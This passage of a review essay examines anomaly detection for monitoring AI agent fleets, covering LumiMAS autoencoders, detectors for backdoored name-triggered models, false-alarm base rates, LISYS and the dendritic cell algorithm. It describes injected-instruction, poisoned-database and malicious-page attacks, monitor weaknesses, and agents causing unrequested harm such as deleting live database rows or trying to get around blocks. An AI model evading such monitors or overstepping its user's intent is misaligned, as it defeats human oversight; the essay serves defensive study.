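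The detector consists of autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs rebuilds such runs accurately, so a large error suggests an anomaly. One autoencoder handles the 35 numbers and another handles the embeddings. Both process the agents' steps in order. A third combines the compressed versions from the other two.

Solomon and colleagues tested the monitor on seven applications, each with three or five agents. Two plan trips, one writes short stories, one creates Instagram posts and one analyses home inspections. The other two answer questions and are designed to provoke hallucination (made-up information) and social bias.

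The researchers caused the failures in the first five applications themselves. They inserted instructions into users' requests to the trip planners and the story writer. Some instructions forced output the software could not read, which wasted the agents' time. Others added false information or made an agent misbehave under a condition tied to its name. For the Instagram application, they set up a web page that lured agents into repeatedly following deceptive links. For the home inspections, they put false information into the database that the agents consult.

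They simulated over 2,000 normal runs of each application. They chose the alarm threshold using 100 normal and 100 faulty runs, and tested the detector on another 200 runs split the same way. The autoencoders were trained only on normal runs, but they chose the threshold using examples of the failure the detector would have to find. An operator facing an unknown attack would have no such examples.

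The table below gives the results on one of the two software platforms, with GPT-4o mini as the agents' language model. The false-positive rate is the share of normal runs that raised an alarm.

| Failure | Combined detector: caught | Combined detector: false positives | Text alone: caught | Text alone: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page | 94% | 6% | 91% | 9% |
| Inserted instructions, average of three attacks | 84% | 24% | 86% | 23% |
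| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 63% | 20% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| False information in the database | 61% | 65% | 71% | 28% |

The malicious web page was easy to detect because it made the agents loop, which affected almost every measurement. False information in the database is more like the fraudster's line in the retailer's notes. In that test, the combined detector flagged a larger share of normal runs than of faulty ones. The agents presumably took about as long and used about as many tools as usual, so the 35 numbers added mostly noise. When Solomon and colleagues merged the numbers and the text before compression instead of after, the detector caught 82% of the faulty runs, with 38% false positives.

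Results also varied between applications. The combined detector caught 99% of the attacks on the story writer with 1% false positives. On the second platform's trip planner, it had 38% false positives, compared with 9% for text alone. No version was best for every application, and an operator might not know which to choose without examples of the failures.

Solomon and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o mini with o3-mini and trained new detectors for it. For hallucination, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 12% to 38%. They suggest that o3-mini's shorter exchanges gave the detector less text to work with.

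Small changes to an application had very different effects on the false-positive rate. Rewording the description of one agent in a trip planner raised the rate from 25% to 27%. Adding a tool for checking the weather raised it to 89%, even though the planner was still doing the same job. Retraining the detector takes about an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator would first need to collect new normal runs.

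LumiMAS passes its alarms to a language model, which classifies the type of failure and can dismiss an alarm as harmless. This cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average. But the model often misclassified attacks as hallucinations, so its explanations could mislead an investigator.

### Fixed test questions

An operator can avoid the problem of changing tasks by asking agents the same questions every time. The retailer might ask its agents each night what they would do about a kettle that arrived cracked. Answers vary because of random sampling, so it could ask 20 times. If agents asked for a photograph in 19 answers in February and 3 in June, the drift would be obvious. The agents would need to consult their shared notes during the test, since the habit developed there.

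*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents without giving them a task and found patterns of behaviour that recurred across runs and differed between models. This is some indirect evidence that normal behaviour can be learned, because it suggests that agents can behave consistently under fixed conditions despite random sampling. The study does not show how much agents' answers to particular questions vary, or whether a harmful change would stand out from that variation. The differences between models also mean that the retailer would need a new baseline after each model update.

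A fixed test can find only changes that affect the answers to its questions. In the retailer's case, the fraudster's line affects only customers who quote a certain code, which no one would think to include in a test. Fixed questions are therefore better at detecting broad drift than a targeted compromise.

### Internal activations

An agent's activations might reveal a problem that its words do not. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to behave differently depending on the name in the prompt. The models were trained to answer correctly if the name came from one group, which included Alice, and to follow a faulty rule if it came from the other, which included Bob.

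The main detectors were trained on activations from easy questions with Alice-type names. They were then tested on distinguishing the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with names that were not in the training data. One detector measured how far the new activations lay from the average of the normal activations, adjusting for how much the normal activations varied.

The detectors' average AUROC on addition was 0.93 for Llama and 0.86 for Mistral. On judging the sentiment of a text, it was 0.53 and 0.49, no better than guessing, although both models had learned the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Most detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so switching between them would not have helped much.

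Other methods define normal activity differently. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates whether a new output depends on the same internal mechanisms as a set of trusted examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, so a large difference between the two models on a new prompt is a warning sign. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this reliably reveals hidden behaviour, and that an attack designed to defeat the method worked only when it also removed the hidden behaviour.

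This result is encouraging for an operator who suspects that somebody has tampered with a model. It may not help with the retailer's notes, because there the model is unchanged and the problem lies in the text it reads. A faithful copy that read the same notes would probably go wrong in the same way. Many operators also cannot use activations, because they rent their models from a company that does not provide them.

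### Performance on unfamiliar work

A detector can seem to have learned normal behaviour when it has only memorised particular tasks. Zavrak measured this by also splitting the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing. The AUROC for one classifier given no content rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it could recognise which tools went with which task. With content, it rose from 0.89 to 0.99. Johnston and colleagues found a similar effect. In an earlier version of their dataset, every normal prompt named Alice and every faulty one named Bob, so the detectors could use the name to tell them apart. With more names in the dataset, detection became harder on most tasks.

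Most of the other evidence comes from tasks similar to those used in training. Solomon and colleagues trained and tested on separate runs, but both sets came from the same application. Johnston and colleagues used harder questions and new names, but the type of question, such as addition, stayed the same. *Trajectory Guard* reports that even its more successful method of matching traces to tasks was brittle and transferred badly between formats.

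Premise 1 is therefore plausible for the retailer, whose agents do one job with a few tools and hold enough conversations to supply the normal data. Its monitor should record what the agents write and send to their tools, as well as the order of their calls, and the retailer should expect to retrain it whenever the tools or the model change. The premise is much less plausible for a fleet of general-purpose assistants, whose users bring new kinds of work every day. For them, comparing each trace with its own task, as *Trajectory Guard* does, seems more promising than keeping one record of everything the fleet normally does.

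## How many false alarms the operators would face

Premise 2 is that false alarms are few enough to investigate. In older systems, their number depended heavily on how the detector described normal behaviour. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) showed this in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, using recordings that Forrest's group had made of four Unix programs. One was a name server, which looks up the numerical addresses of computers on the internet. The researchers trained two detectors on 21 days of its system calls and tested them on another 12 days.

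One detector stored pairs of calls ("lookahead pairs"), as Forrest's group did in 1996, and the other stored exact sequences ("full sequences"), as the group did in 1998.

| Calls in the window | False alarms a day, lookahead pairs | False alarms a day, full sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 32 | 7.11 | 1,534 |

With a window of 32 calls, the full-sequence detector raised more than one false alarm a minute. Longer windows cause more alarms because a longer run of calls is less likely to have occurred before.

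### Why the more general method is quieter

Suppose the retailer's monitor uses a window of three actions and has recorded three normal runs:

- look up the order, ask for a photograph, pay the refund
- read the notes, ask for a photograph, refuse the refund
- look up the order, consult a colleague, refuse the refund

An agent then looks up an order, asks for a photograph and refuses the refund. The full-sequence method raises an alarm because this exact sequence is new, but the lookahead-pairs method does not, because every pair in it has occurred before. "Look up" came directly before "ask", "ask" came directly before "refuse", and "refuse" came two places after "look up".

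With a window of six calls, the full-sequence detector accepted 958 sequences as normal for the name server. Lookahead pairs accepted about 9.4 million, roughly 10,000 times as many, but reduced false alarms only by a factor of 35. The server probably never produced most of the additional sequences. Some could be attacks, so lookahead pairs are easier to fool by imitating normal behaviour. In earlier tests by Forrest's group, however, the two methods detected attacks about equally well with windows of six to ten calls.

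Inoue and Somayaji also tried comparing only 10 randomly chosen positions in a window of 32 calls, which cut the full-sequence detector's false alarms from 1,534 a day to about 16. They tested this version against only one attack, which it still detected.

The name server was an unusually easy case. With six-call windows, lookahead pairs raised about 1 false alarm per million calls on the name server, 117 on the printing program lpr and 266 on sendmail. On lpr, lookahead pairs did no better than full sequences. Inoue and Somayaji thought this was because the lpr recordings were short and came from many different machines. An operator therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one group of agents will hold for another.

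The name server's rate of one false alarm every four days is easy to handle, but a fleet of 500 such servers would raise about 130 a day.

### How LISYS suppressed false alarms

Forrest's group put more work into false alarms in LISYS, its network monitor, which Hofmeyr (1999) described in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*. LISYS encodes each connection between two computers as a 49-bit string and compares it with random detectors, using the contiguous-positions rule with *r* = 12.

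A detector has to get through three stages:

1. *A trial period.* LISYS deletes a new detector if it matches any connection during its first days, 14 by default. This is negative selection on live traffic.

2. *An activation threshold.* After the trial, a detector raises an alarm only once it has accumulated several matches, 10 by default. The count can also fall over time, so that a few isolated matches do not add up to an alarm. Attacks tend to produce many unusual connections in a short time, and Hofmeyr expected harmless surprises to be more spread out.

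3. *Human confirmation.* An operator has a limited time, typically a day, to confirm an alarm. If nobody does, LISYS deletes the detector so that it cannot repeat the mistake. A confirmed detector is kept indefinitely and needs only one match to raise later alarms.

Hofmeyr tested the system on a university network of 50 computers, which opened about 25,000 connections a day. The table shows the number of false alarms a day during a test week without attacks.

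| | Detectors never deleted | Deleted a day after a false alarm | Deleted after about six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm at the first match** | 70.3 | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| **Alarm after 10 matches** | 7.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The threshold reduced false alarms more than human confirmation did, and with it the system still detected all seven real incidents in the separate attack recordings. Human confirmation relies on the operator being quick and always right. LISYS treats an alarm as false if the operator doesn't respond, so an operator who was too busy would cause it to delete detectors that had found real attacks.

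Hofmeyr concluded that some false alarms would always occur, even with a longer recording of normal traffic. Many normal connections were very rare, and he estimated that it would take about 300 days for every normal connection to appear at least once. Adding a second network roughly doubled the number of distinct normal connections, but he calculated that it raised false alarms by only 50%. This is mildly encouraging for operators of large fleets, if their agents' rare behaviour follows a similar pattern.

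### What the quieter settings missed

In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simpler version of the system, without human confirmation, on a network of six computers. False alarms fell roughly linearly as the trial period grew, and a threshold of 10 again worked best. But with the resulting settings, the system clearly detected only two attacks in one group of five.

The group then ran the full system, LISYS, on 62 days of traffic from a network with 17 active machines. For comparison, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, used a program that stored all 860 distinct connections from the first 30 days and flagged everything else. That program caught 97.7% of the attack packets but raised 101.7 false alarms a day. LISYS caught 61.4% of the packets and raised 4.1 false alarms a day.

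An operator needs to catch only one packet of an attack to start an investigation. By this standard, LISYS detected a denial-of-service attack in 119 of 120 runs, but it detected an attack on the firewall in only one run. The firewall attack consisted of 12 packets, while a detector in this experiment normally needed 100 matches to raise an alarm. A compromised agent may likewise do its damage in a single action, such as sending a customer's records to a stranger.

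Some of the improvement did not require immune-style detectors. When Glickman and colleagues added human confirmation and a looser matching rule to the simple list, it raised around 20 false alarms a day and caught 80% to 98% of attack packets. LISYS was better only if the operator needed fewer than about ten false alarms a day. Its advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers adjusted two of its settings using the same data, including the attacks.

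These networks were small. LISYS raised 4.1 false alarms a day from about 6,700 packets, a rate of 0.06%. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how many attacks there are to find.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that a detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Let *I* mean that an event is part of an intrusion, and *A* that the detector raises an alarm. The operator wants to know P(*I* | *A*), the probability that an alarm points to an intrusion, which is the detector's precision. Bayes' theorem gives

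P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)].

P(*I*) is the base rate, P(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate and P(*A* | not *I*) is the false-positive rate. The numerator is the share of all events that are intrusions and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and raise an alarm, to cover all alarms. If intrusions are rare, P(not *I*) is close to 1, so false alarms can make up most of the denominator even when the false-positive rate is small.

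Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers, which produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate was 20 in a million. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the precision is

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001) ≈ 66%.

Reducing the detection rate to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers precision to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The false-positive rate therefore affects precision much more than the detection rate does.

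Axelsson knew of no computer security experiments on whether people keep investigating alarms when many are false, so he turned to research on control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

Most of the anomaly detectors in his comparison had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for his imagined site. A few systems came close to what he required, including two that learned from the system calls of individual Unix programs, whose behaviour is unusually regular.

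### Two million sessions a day

The same calculation applies to AI agents. Suppose a large operator's agents handle 2 million sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful sessions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise 18 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones a day, so its precision would be 18 / 2,018, or 0.9%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the operator would need 42 people working eight hours a day to find those 18 sessions.

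| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 18 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 18 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 18 | 8.3% |
| 0.0009% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be about the base rate times the detection rate. Here that is 10 in a million times 0.9, or 9 in a million. LumiMAS's false-positive rate on the story writer, one of its best results, is 1%, more than 1,000 times that level.

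If the retailer's 500 agents hold 20,000 conversations a day, the same monitor raises only about 20 false alarms, which one person could investigate in an afternoon. But at the same base rate, it finds a harmful conversation only once every five or six days, after more than 100 false alarms, and by then the investigator may have stopped paying attention.

These results depend on the base rate, which is a guess. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, perhaps because a fraud had spread among customers, precision would be 47% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The argument is also weak for drift that affects most of the fleet. For example, the retailer could discover June's missing photographs by reading a few dozen conversations.

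### Alarm volumes from deployed AI

Security teams already receive many AI-related alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that these alerts rose by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. It classifies 94.1% of them as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, so a team that investigated every alert would find about one genuine risk in 17. These figures cover AI-related alerts in general, so they are only a rough guide to how many false alarms an anomaly detector for agents would produce.

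Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. A language model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and in 2.4% of those where an automatic check reviewed the actions. Most flagged sessions therefore did not contain this kind of harm, but the percentages are not quite measures of precision, because the safety systems may have flagged a session for some other good reason.

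The automatic check, called auto mode, reviews each tool call and blocks those that look dangerous. At the software company Gusto, it blocked at least one call in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the check is useful, but it could equally be a sign of frequent false alarms, since we don't know how many of the blocks were justified.

### Pooling alarms by agent

Operators could face fewer false alarms if the system alerted them only after the same agent had triggered several detections, much as LISYS waits for repeated matches. Axelsson conceded that his calculation was less suited to a detector looking for an impostor, because an impostor might leave many more traces than a single break-in would.

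Suppose the 2 million sessions belong to 20,000 agents with 100 sessions each, and the monitor alerts a person only when an agent has three flagged sessions in a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a normal agent averages 0.1 flagged sessions a day. If the flags are independent, its chance of having three or more is about 0.015%, so the operator can expect about three false alarms a day instead of 2,000.

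The effect on detection depends on how the harmful sessions are distributed among agents. If two compromised agents each run ten harmful sessions, the monitor will almost certainly catch both, and two of its five alarms will be true. If the 20 harmful sessions belong to 20 different agents, each agent would be caught only if it also had two false flags on the same day as its true one. The monitor would then catch about one harmful session every 12 days.

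It is also generous to assume that false alarms are independent. Balthrop and colleagues expected them to arrive at a fairly steady rate, but Glickman and colleagues later observed that they can also come in clusters. The retailer's agents would probably produce them. A kettle recall could leave the same agent handling dozens of unusual but legitimate refunds in a day, and a new entry in the shared notes could change the behaviour of all 500 agents at once. Agents that learn from their work would cause still more false alarms.

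Pooling is therefore most useful against an agent that keeps misbehaving, and nearly useless against a single harmful act.

### A second, costlier check

A fast monitor can instead pass its alarms to a slower, more careful one, which is roughly how auto mode works. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the calls, and 0.4% were still wrongly flagged after the second stage.

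The second stage also dismissed some correct alarms. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6%. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) gives a miss rate of 17% for the full system. Both rates are uncertain because there were so few cases.

If a second check had the same effect on the fleet's 2,018 alarms, about 94 false alarms and 16 true ones would remain. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 15%, and two or three people could investigate all the remaining alarms. The second check would examine only one session in 1,000, so the operator could have a large language model read each of these sessions in full.

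LumiMAS reduced false alarms by 60% with its second check. The same reduction would leave 800 false alarms in the fleet example. Another system might not do as well, because the improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both flag an unfamiliar kind of customer, the second will confirm the first one's false alarms. A check could also look for signs of damage in addition to unusual behaviour, an idea that has a counterpart in immunology.

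False-positive rates per tool call can also be misleadingly low. If the rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, a session with 50 tool calls has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Operators comparing monitors need to check whether each rate is per call, per session or per day.

### Automatic but mild responses

A false alarm matters less if nobody has to investigate it. When auto mode blocks a tool call, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. The system returns to manual approval if it blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, which also limits how long a misbehaving agent can keep trying to get around the blocks. Inoue and Somayaji mention an earlier anomaly detector, pH, that also had a mild response to unusual behaviour: it delayed the program's system calls.

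In the fleet example, 2,000 false alarms would then briefly delay one session in 1,000. The retailer could hold an unusual refund until the customer sent a photograph, which would annoy about 20 customers a day but require no investigator.

People may be a weak safeguard if they have to approve action after action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's requests, but this alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the requests are probably harmless.

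Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and testers may be less careful in a test environment than with their own files. But the decline within sessions is what Axelsson feared, and it suggests that adding human reviewers would help less than the fleet calculation implies.

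Mild responses work best when the monitor can identify a particular action to stop. Auto mode can do this because it checks each action against rules and the user's request, whereas an anomaly detector may report only that a whole session looks unusual. The retailer could still hold the refund at the end of such a session. If the anomaly were a gradual change in the shared notes, it would be harder to decide what to hold, and a person would have to read the entries to work out which were wrong. The retailer could have someone do this for 20 alarms a day, but an operator with 2,000 would have to let automatic checks dismiss most of them and accept that some harmful cases would be dismissed by mistake.

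## Whether unusual behaviour is harmful behaviour

Premise 3 is that unusual behaviour is usually harmful behaviour. The retailer's agents could produce any of four combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | An agent looks up an order, asks for a photograph and refunds a broken kettle. | Since its first day, an agent has refused refunds on faulty sale items, although the retailer's policy allows them. |
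| **Unusual** | An agent handles its first complaint in Welsh. | An agent sends forty refunds to one new bank account. |

The monitor raises a false alarm on the complaint in Welsh and misses the wrongful refusals. Making it more sensitive would not help it catch the refusals, because the agent was already making them when the retailer recorded the baseline. If somebody then corrects the agent, it will start to refund sale items for the first time, and the monitor may raise an alarm about those refunds.

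### The assumptions inherited from Denning

The premise that unusual behaviour signals harm goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who wrote in 1987 that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), Gates and Taylor argued that researchers had applied her idea to whole networks without checking that it still held beyond single computers. They disputed nine assumptions they found in published work, and most of their objections also apply to AI agents.

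| Assumption | Gates and Taylor's objection | Does the objection apply to AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous | Intruders can shape an attack to fit a detector's blind spots | Yes, since harmful instructions can arrive in ordinary-looking messages |
| Attacks are rare | Hostile scans can outnumber real connections | Sometimes, for agents that read public web pages or e-mail |
| Anomalies are malicious | Faulty equipment and unusual software also cause them | Yes, since product recalls and new tools do the same |
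| Attack-free training data exist | Live traffic contains scans and worms | Yes, if the agents have already dealt with the public |
| Simulated data are representative | The standard test data lacked the variety of real traffic | Yes, since many tests of agents use simulated tasks and inserted faults |
| Normal traffic stays the same | It varies between sites and over time | Yes, since models, tools and tasks change |
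| False-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable | Even 1% can mean thousands of alarms a day | Yes, for a large fleet |
| Everyone agrees on what is malicious | One site permits file sharing that another forbids | Yes, since one shop lets its agents offer discounts and another does not |
| Administrators can interpret anomalies | They are too busy | Partly, since a language model can summarise a trace but may misjudge it |

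On one day, 138 outside computers scanned the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, making about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If scans count as attacks, a detector that treats common traffic as normal will learn to accept them. Unusual traffic can also be harmless. A 1990 study of a university department's network traced its anomalies to causes such as a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, none of them malicious. A 2005 study found eight kinds of anomaly in network traffic, of which only four were potentially malicious.

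Gates and Taylor called their paper a provocative discussion, and they chose studies that suited their argument. They did not measure how often anomalies are harmful. They also acknowledged that Denning may have been right about the single computers of 1987. The retailer's agents are more like those computers than like the internet, so premise 3, like premise 1, is more plausible for these agents than for general-purpose assistants.

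Their main recommendation was that an operator first decide which malicious activities matter, then work out which features of those activities might look unusual, and build a detector for those features. But such a detector may miss attacks that nobody foresaw.

### Danger theory

Immunologists had a similar argument about whether the immune system attacks whatever is foreign. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin, in *Artificial Immune Systems*, list several facts that fit badly with that idea. The immune system tolerates helpful gut bacteria and the changes of pregnancy. Vaccines often need added microbial material before the body responds to them. The immune system also sometimes attacks harmless pollen or the body's own tissue.

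In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed danger theory, which holds that the immune system responds to damage rather than foreignness. Cells killed by injury spill their contents, unlike cells that die normally. Dendritic cells in the tissues pick up debris and chemical signals from dying cells. If the signals indicate injury, the dendritic cells activate T cells that recognise the debris. If the signals indicate normal death, they make those T cells tolerate it.

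The self–nonself theory predicts that the immune system will respond to a harmless foreign substance but not to the body's own tissue when that tissue is dangerous. Danger theory predicts the opposite in both cases.

Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, credit Matzinger with a clear criterion for what starts an immune response, namely damage, but they doubt that it explains immunity in general. Some microbial molecules provoke a response without any damage. Matzinger attributed transplant rejection to injury from the surgery, yet patients do not reject grafts of their own tissue, which also require surgery. She also held that tumours provoke no response because they are healthy, growing cells, but later work showed that the body does respond to tumours and eliminates many of them.

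They also found the word "danger" too flexible and preferred "damage". If a response to harmless food counts as proof that the body perceived danger, the theory can explain any response after the event but can't predict one. Much of the damage in an infection comes from the immune response itself, so damage may be an effect of the response rather than its cause. Land and Messmer (2012), who had proposed a related theory, were more sympathetic in *The danger theory in view of the injury hypothesis*. The dispute continues, and *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* points out that distinguishing danger from non-danger is difficult in much the same way as distinguishing self from nonself.

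A computer program can use signs of damage whether or not Matzinger was right about the body. But the worries about circular definitions and self-inflicted damage also apply to programs.

### The dendritic cell algorithm, step by step

The dendritic cell algorithm takes in two streams of data. One is a list of suspects, such as the programs running on a computer. The other consists of signals about the state of the whole system. Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection*, sort the signals into four categories:

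- *Pathogen signals* are strong signs of an attack, such as a burst of a particular error message. Their name comes from molecules that only microbes produce.
- *Danger signals* rise when something may be wrong, for example when a computer sends an unusual amount of data.
- *Safe signals* rise when the system is behaving steadily, and they offset the pathogen and danger signals.
- *Inflammation* is a general sign of distress that amplifies the other signals but has no effect alone.

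The steps below follow the simplified version that Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin describe, with the final score that Greensmith and Aickelin used.

1. The program creates a population of artificial cells and deals the suspects out among them as they appear.
2. At each time step, every cell reads the signals and updates two weighted sums. One measures the total amount of signal, whatever its kind. The other, *k*, adds the pathogen and danger signals and subtracts the safe signals.
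3. When a cell's total reaches its *migration threshold*, the cell stops collecting. It marks all the suspects it holds as dangerous if *k* is positive, and as safe otherwise. It then empties itself and starts again. Thresholds differ between cells, so some judge short periods and others long ones.
4. A suspect's final score is the share of its appearances that the cells marked as dangerous, from 0 to 1.

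Suppose the retailer wants to know which entry in the shared notes is causing trouble, the one about a late courier or the fraudster's one about a code. The pathogen signal counts messages that match a known scam. The danger signal reflects refunds to accounts that are not on the order, and the safe signal refunds backed by a photograph. For this example, the total is pathogen + danger + safe, and *k* is 2 × pathogen + danger − 2 × safe.

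| Hour | Pathogen | Danger | Safe | Added to total | Added to *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −7 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | +10 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | +10 |

The agents consult the courier note every hour and the code note only in hours 3 and 4. Two cells, A and B, each pick up a note once in every hour that the agents consult it.

Cell A has a threshold of 10. It reaches the threshold after hour 2 with *k* = −14, so it marks two appearances of the courier note as safe. It starts again and reaches the threshold after hour 4 with *k* = 20, so it marks two appearances of each note as dangerous. Cell B has a threshold of 18. It reaches the threshold after hour 3 with *k* = −4, so it marks three appearances of the courier note and one of the code note as safe. It then starts again and is still collecting in hour 4.

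The courier note therefore scores 2/7, or 0.29, and the code note scores 2/3, or 0.67. The retailer has identified the more likely cause without any record of how its agents normally use their notes. But the courier note drew some suspicion only because agents read it when things were going wrong. A harmless note that agents had started reading in hour 3 would have scored the same as the fraudster's note.

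### Experiments on scans and break-ins

Greensmith and Aickelin ran into this problem when they tested the algorithm on a port scan, in which one computer probes many others to find out which services they run. They monitored the scanning computer, as if an insider were misusing it, and the algorithm scored its running programs. In a quiet session, the scanning program and its parent process scored above 0.5 until the scan slowed down. These two programs produced nearly 99% of the recorded activity, so there was almost no innocent activity to confuse with theirs.

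In another session, someone was also using the Firefox browser to download files, chat and read e-mail. The scanner and the browser both averaged 0.16. Greensmith and Aickelin suggested also considering how often each program appeared, since the scanner accounted for about half of all appearances. In a fleet of agents, that would tend to make the busiest agent look most suspicious.

Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin (2013) review more of the algorithm's results in *The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection*. It classified a simpler scan with 100% accuracy "when appropriate thresholds are used", and it distinguished a malicious bot from normal programs on the same machine. They consider it a strength that the algorithm needs no training, but its designers must still know which signals to use. One of the safe signals in the port-scan test was average packet size, which Greensmith and Aickelin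 chose because they had seen this type of scan shrink packets to about 40 bytes. An operator who does not know what the next attack will look like cannot choose signals that way.

Twycross and Aickelin (2009), in *An Immune-Inspired Approach to Anomaly Detection*, built a different detector, twocell, from the same ideas. One type of artificial cell collects a program's system calls and can read its processor use, while another type responds to particular calls. They recorded a vulnerable file-sharing service during two normal sessions, two successful attacks and two failed ones. They compared twocell with a simple list that permitted every call from the normal sessions.

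| | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that came from the attack | 76% | 12–18% |
| Share that the plain list blocked | 9% | 0% |
| Share that twocell blocked | 52% | 30–31% |

Twocell blocked far more of the successful attacks than the plain list did. But in the failed attacks it blocked more calls than the attackers had made, so it must also have blocked at least about 15% to 22% of the normal calls. The plain list permitted 38 kinds of call, while a single run of twocell on one normal session permitted only ten. Twocell's shorter list may explain much of the difference in blocking.

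The comparison also does not test the value of damage signals. Twycross and Aickelin explain in a fuller account, *Information fusion in the immune system*, that they switched off the signal for processor use in their first three experiments, including the evaluation of twocell's list.

### What the cells add to a weighted sum

*Quiet in Class* (Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2013) reports earlier theoretical work showing that the classification stage of the dendritic cell algorithm is equivalent to a linear classifier with fixed weights. It multiplies each signal by a constant, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Such a classifier cannot learn from its mistakes. It also cannot separate some combinations of signals, whatever its weights. For example, large refunds might be fine by day and small ones fine at night, while large refunds at night and small ones by day are suspicious.

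The algorithm also smooths out noise, because each cell's output is based on a period of time rather than a single moment. The period is shorter when the signals are strong. Gu and colleagues tested whether this was useful by combining a trained linear classifier with either a variable or a fixed window. Smoothing helped with noisy data in time order, but the fixed window did better on their synthetic dataset. They left open whether the population of cells or the tracking of suspects adds anything, and remarked that if none of the algorithm's special features helped, designing a new one would be more efficient than repairing it. Their criticism carries some weight because several of them had worked on the algorithm.

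### Darabi's system of language-model agents

*Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the algorithm to AI agents that watch one another. When one agent interacts with another, a program with trainable weights converts the other's text, tool use and response times into three signals. Known attacks, such as inserted instructions, raise the pathogen signal. Nonsensical output or abnormal tool use raises the danger signal, and normal work raises the safe signal.

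The agent adds up each signal separately. Once the combined total passes a threshold, it computes a threat score,

*k* = (w<sub>D</sub>C<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>P</sub>C<sub>P</sub> − w<sub>S</sub>C<sub>S</sub>) / (w<sub>D</sub>C<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>P</sub>C<sub>P</sub> + w<sub>S</sub>C<sub>S</sub>),

where the C's are the totals for danger, pathogen and safe signals and the w's are their weights. With equal weights and totals of 5, 1 and 2, the score is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. It ranges from −1 for safe to 1 for dangerous. There is no population of cells with different thresholds, so this step is again a weighted sum, although the program that produces the signals can learn.

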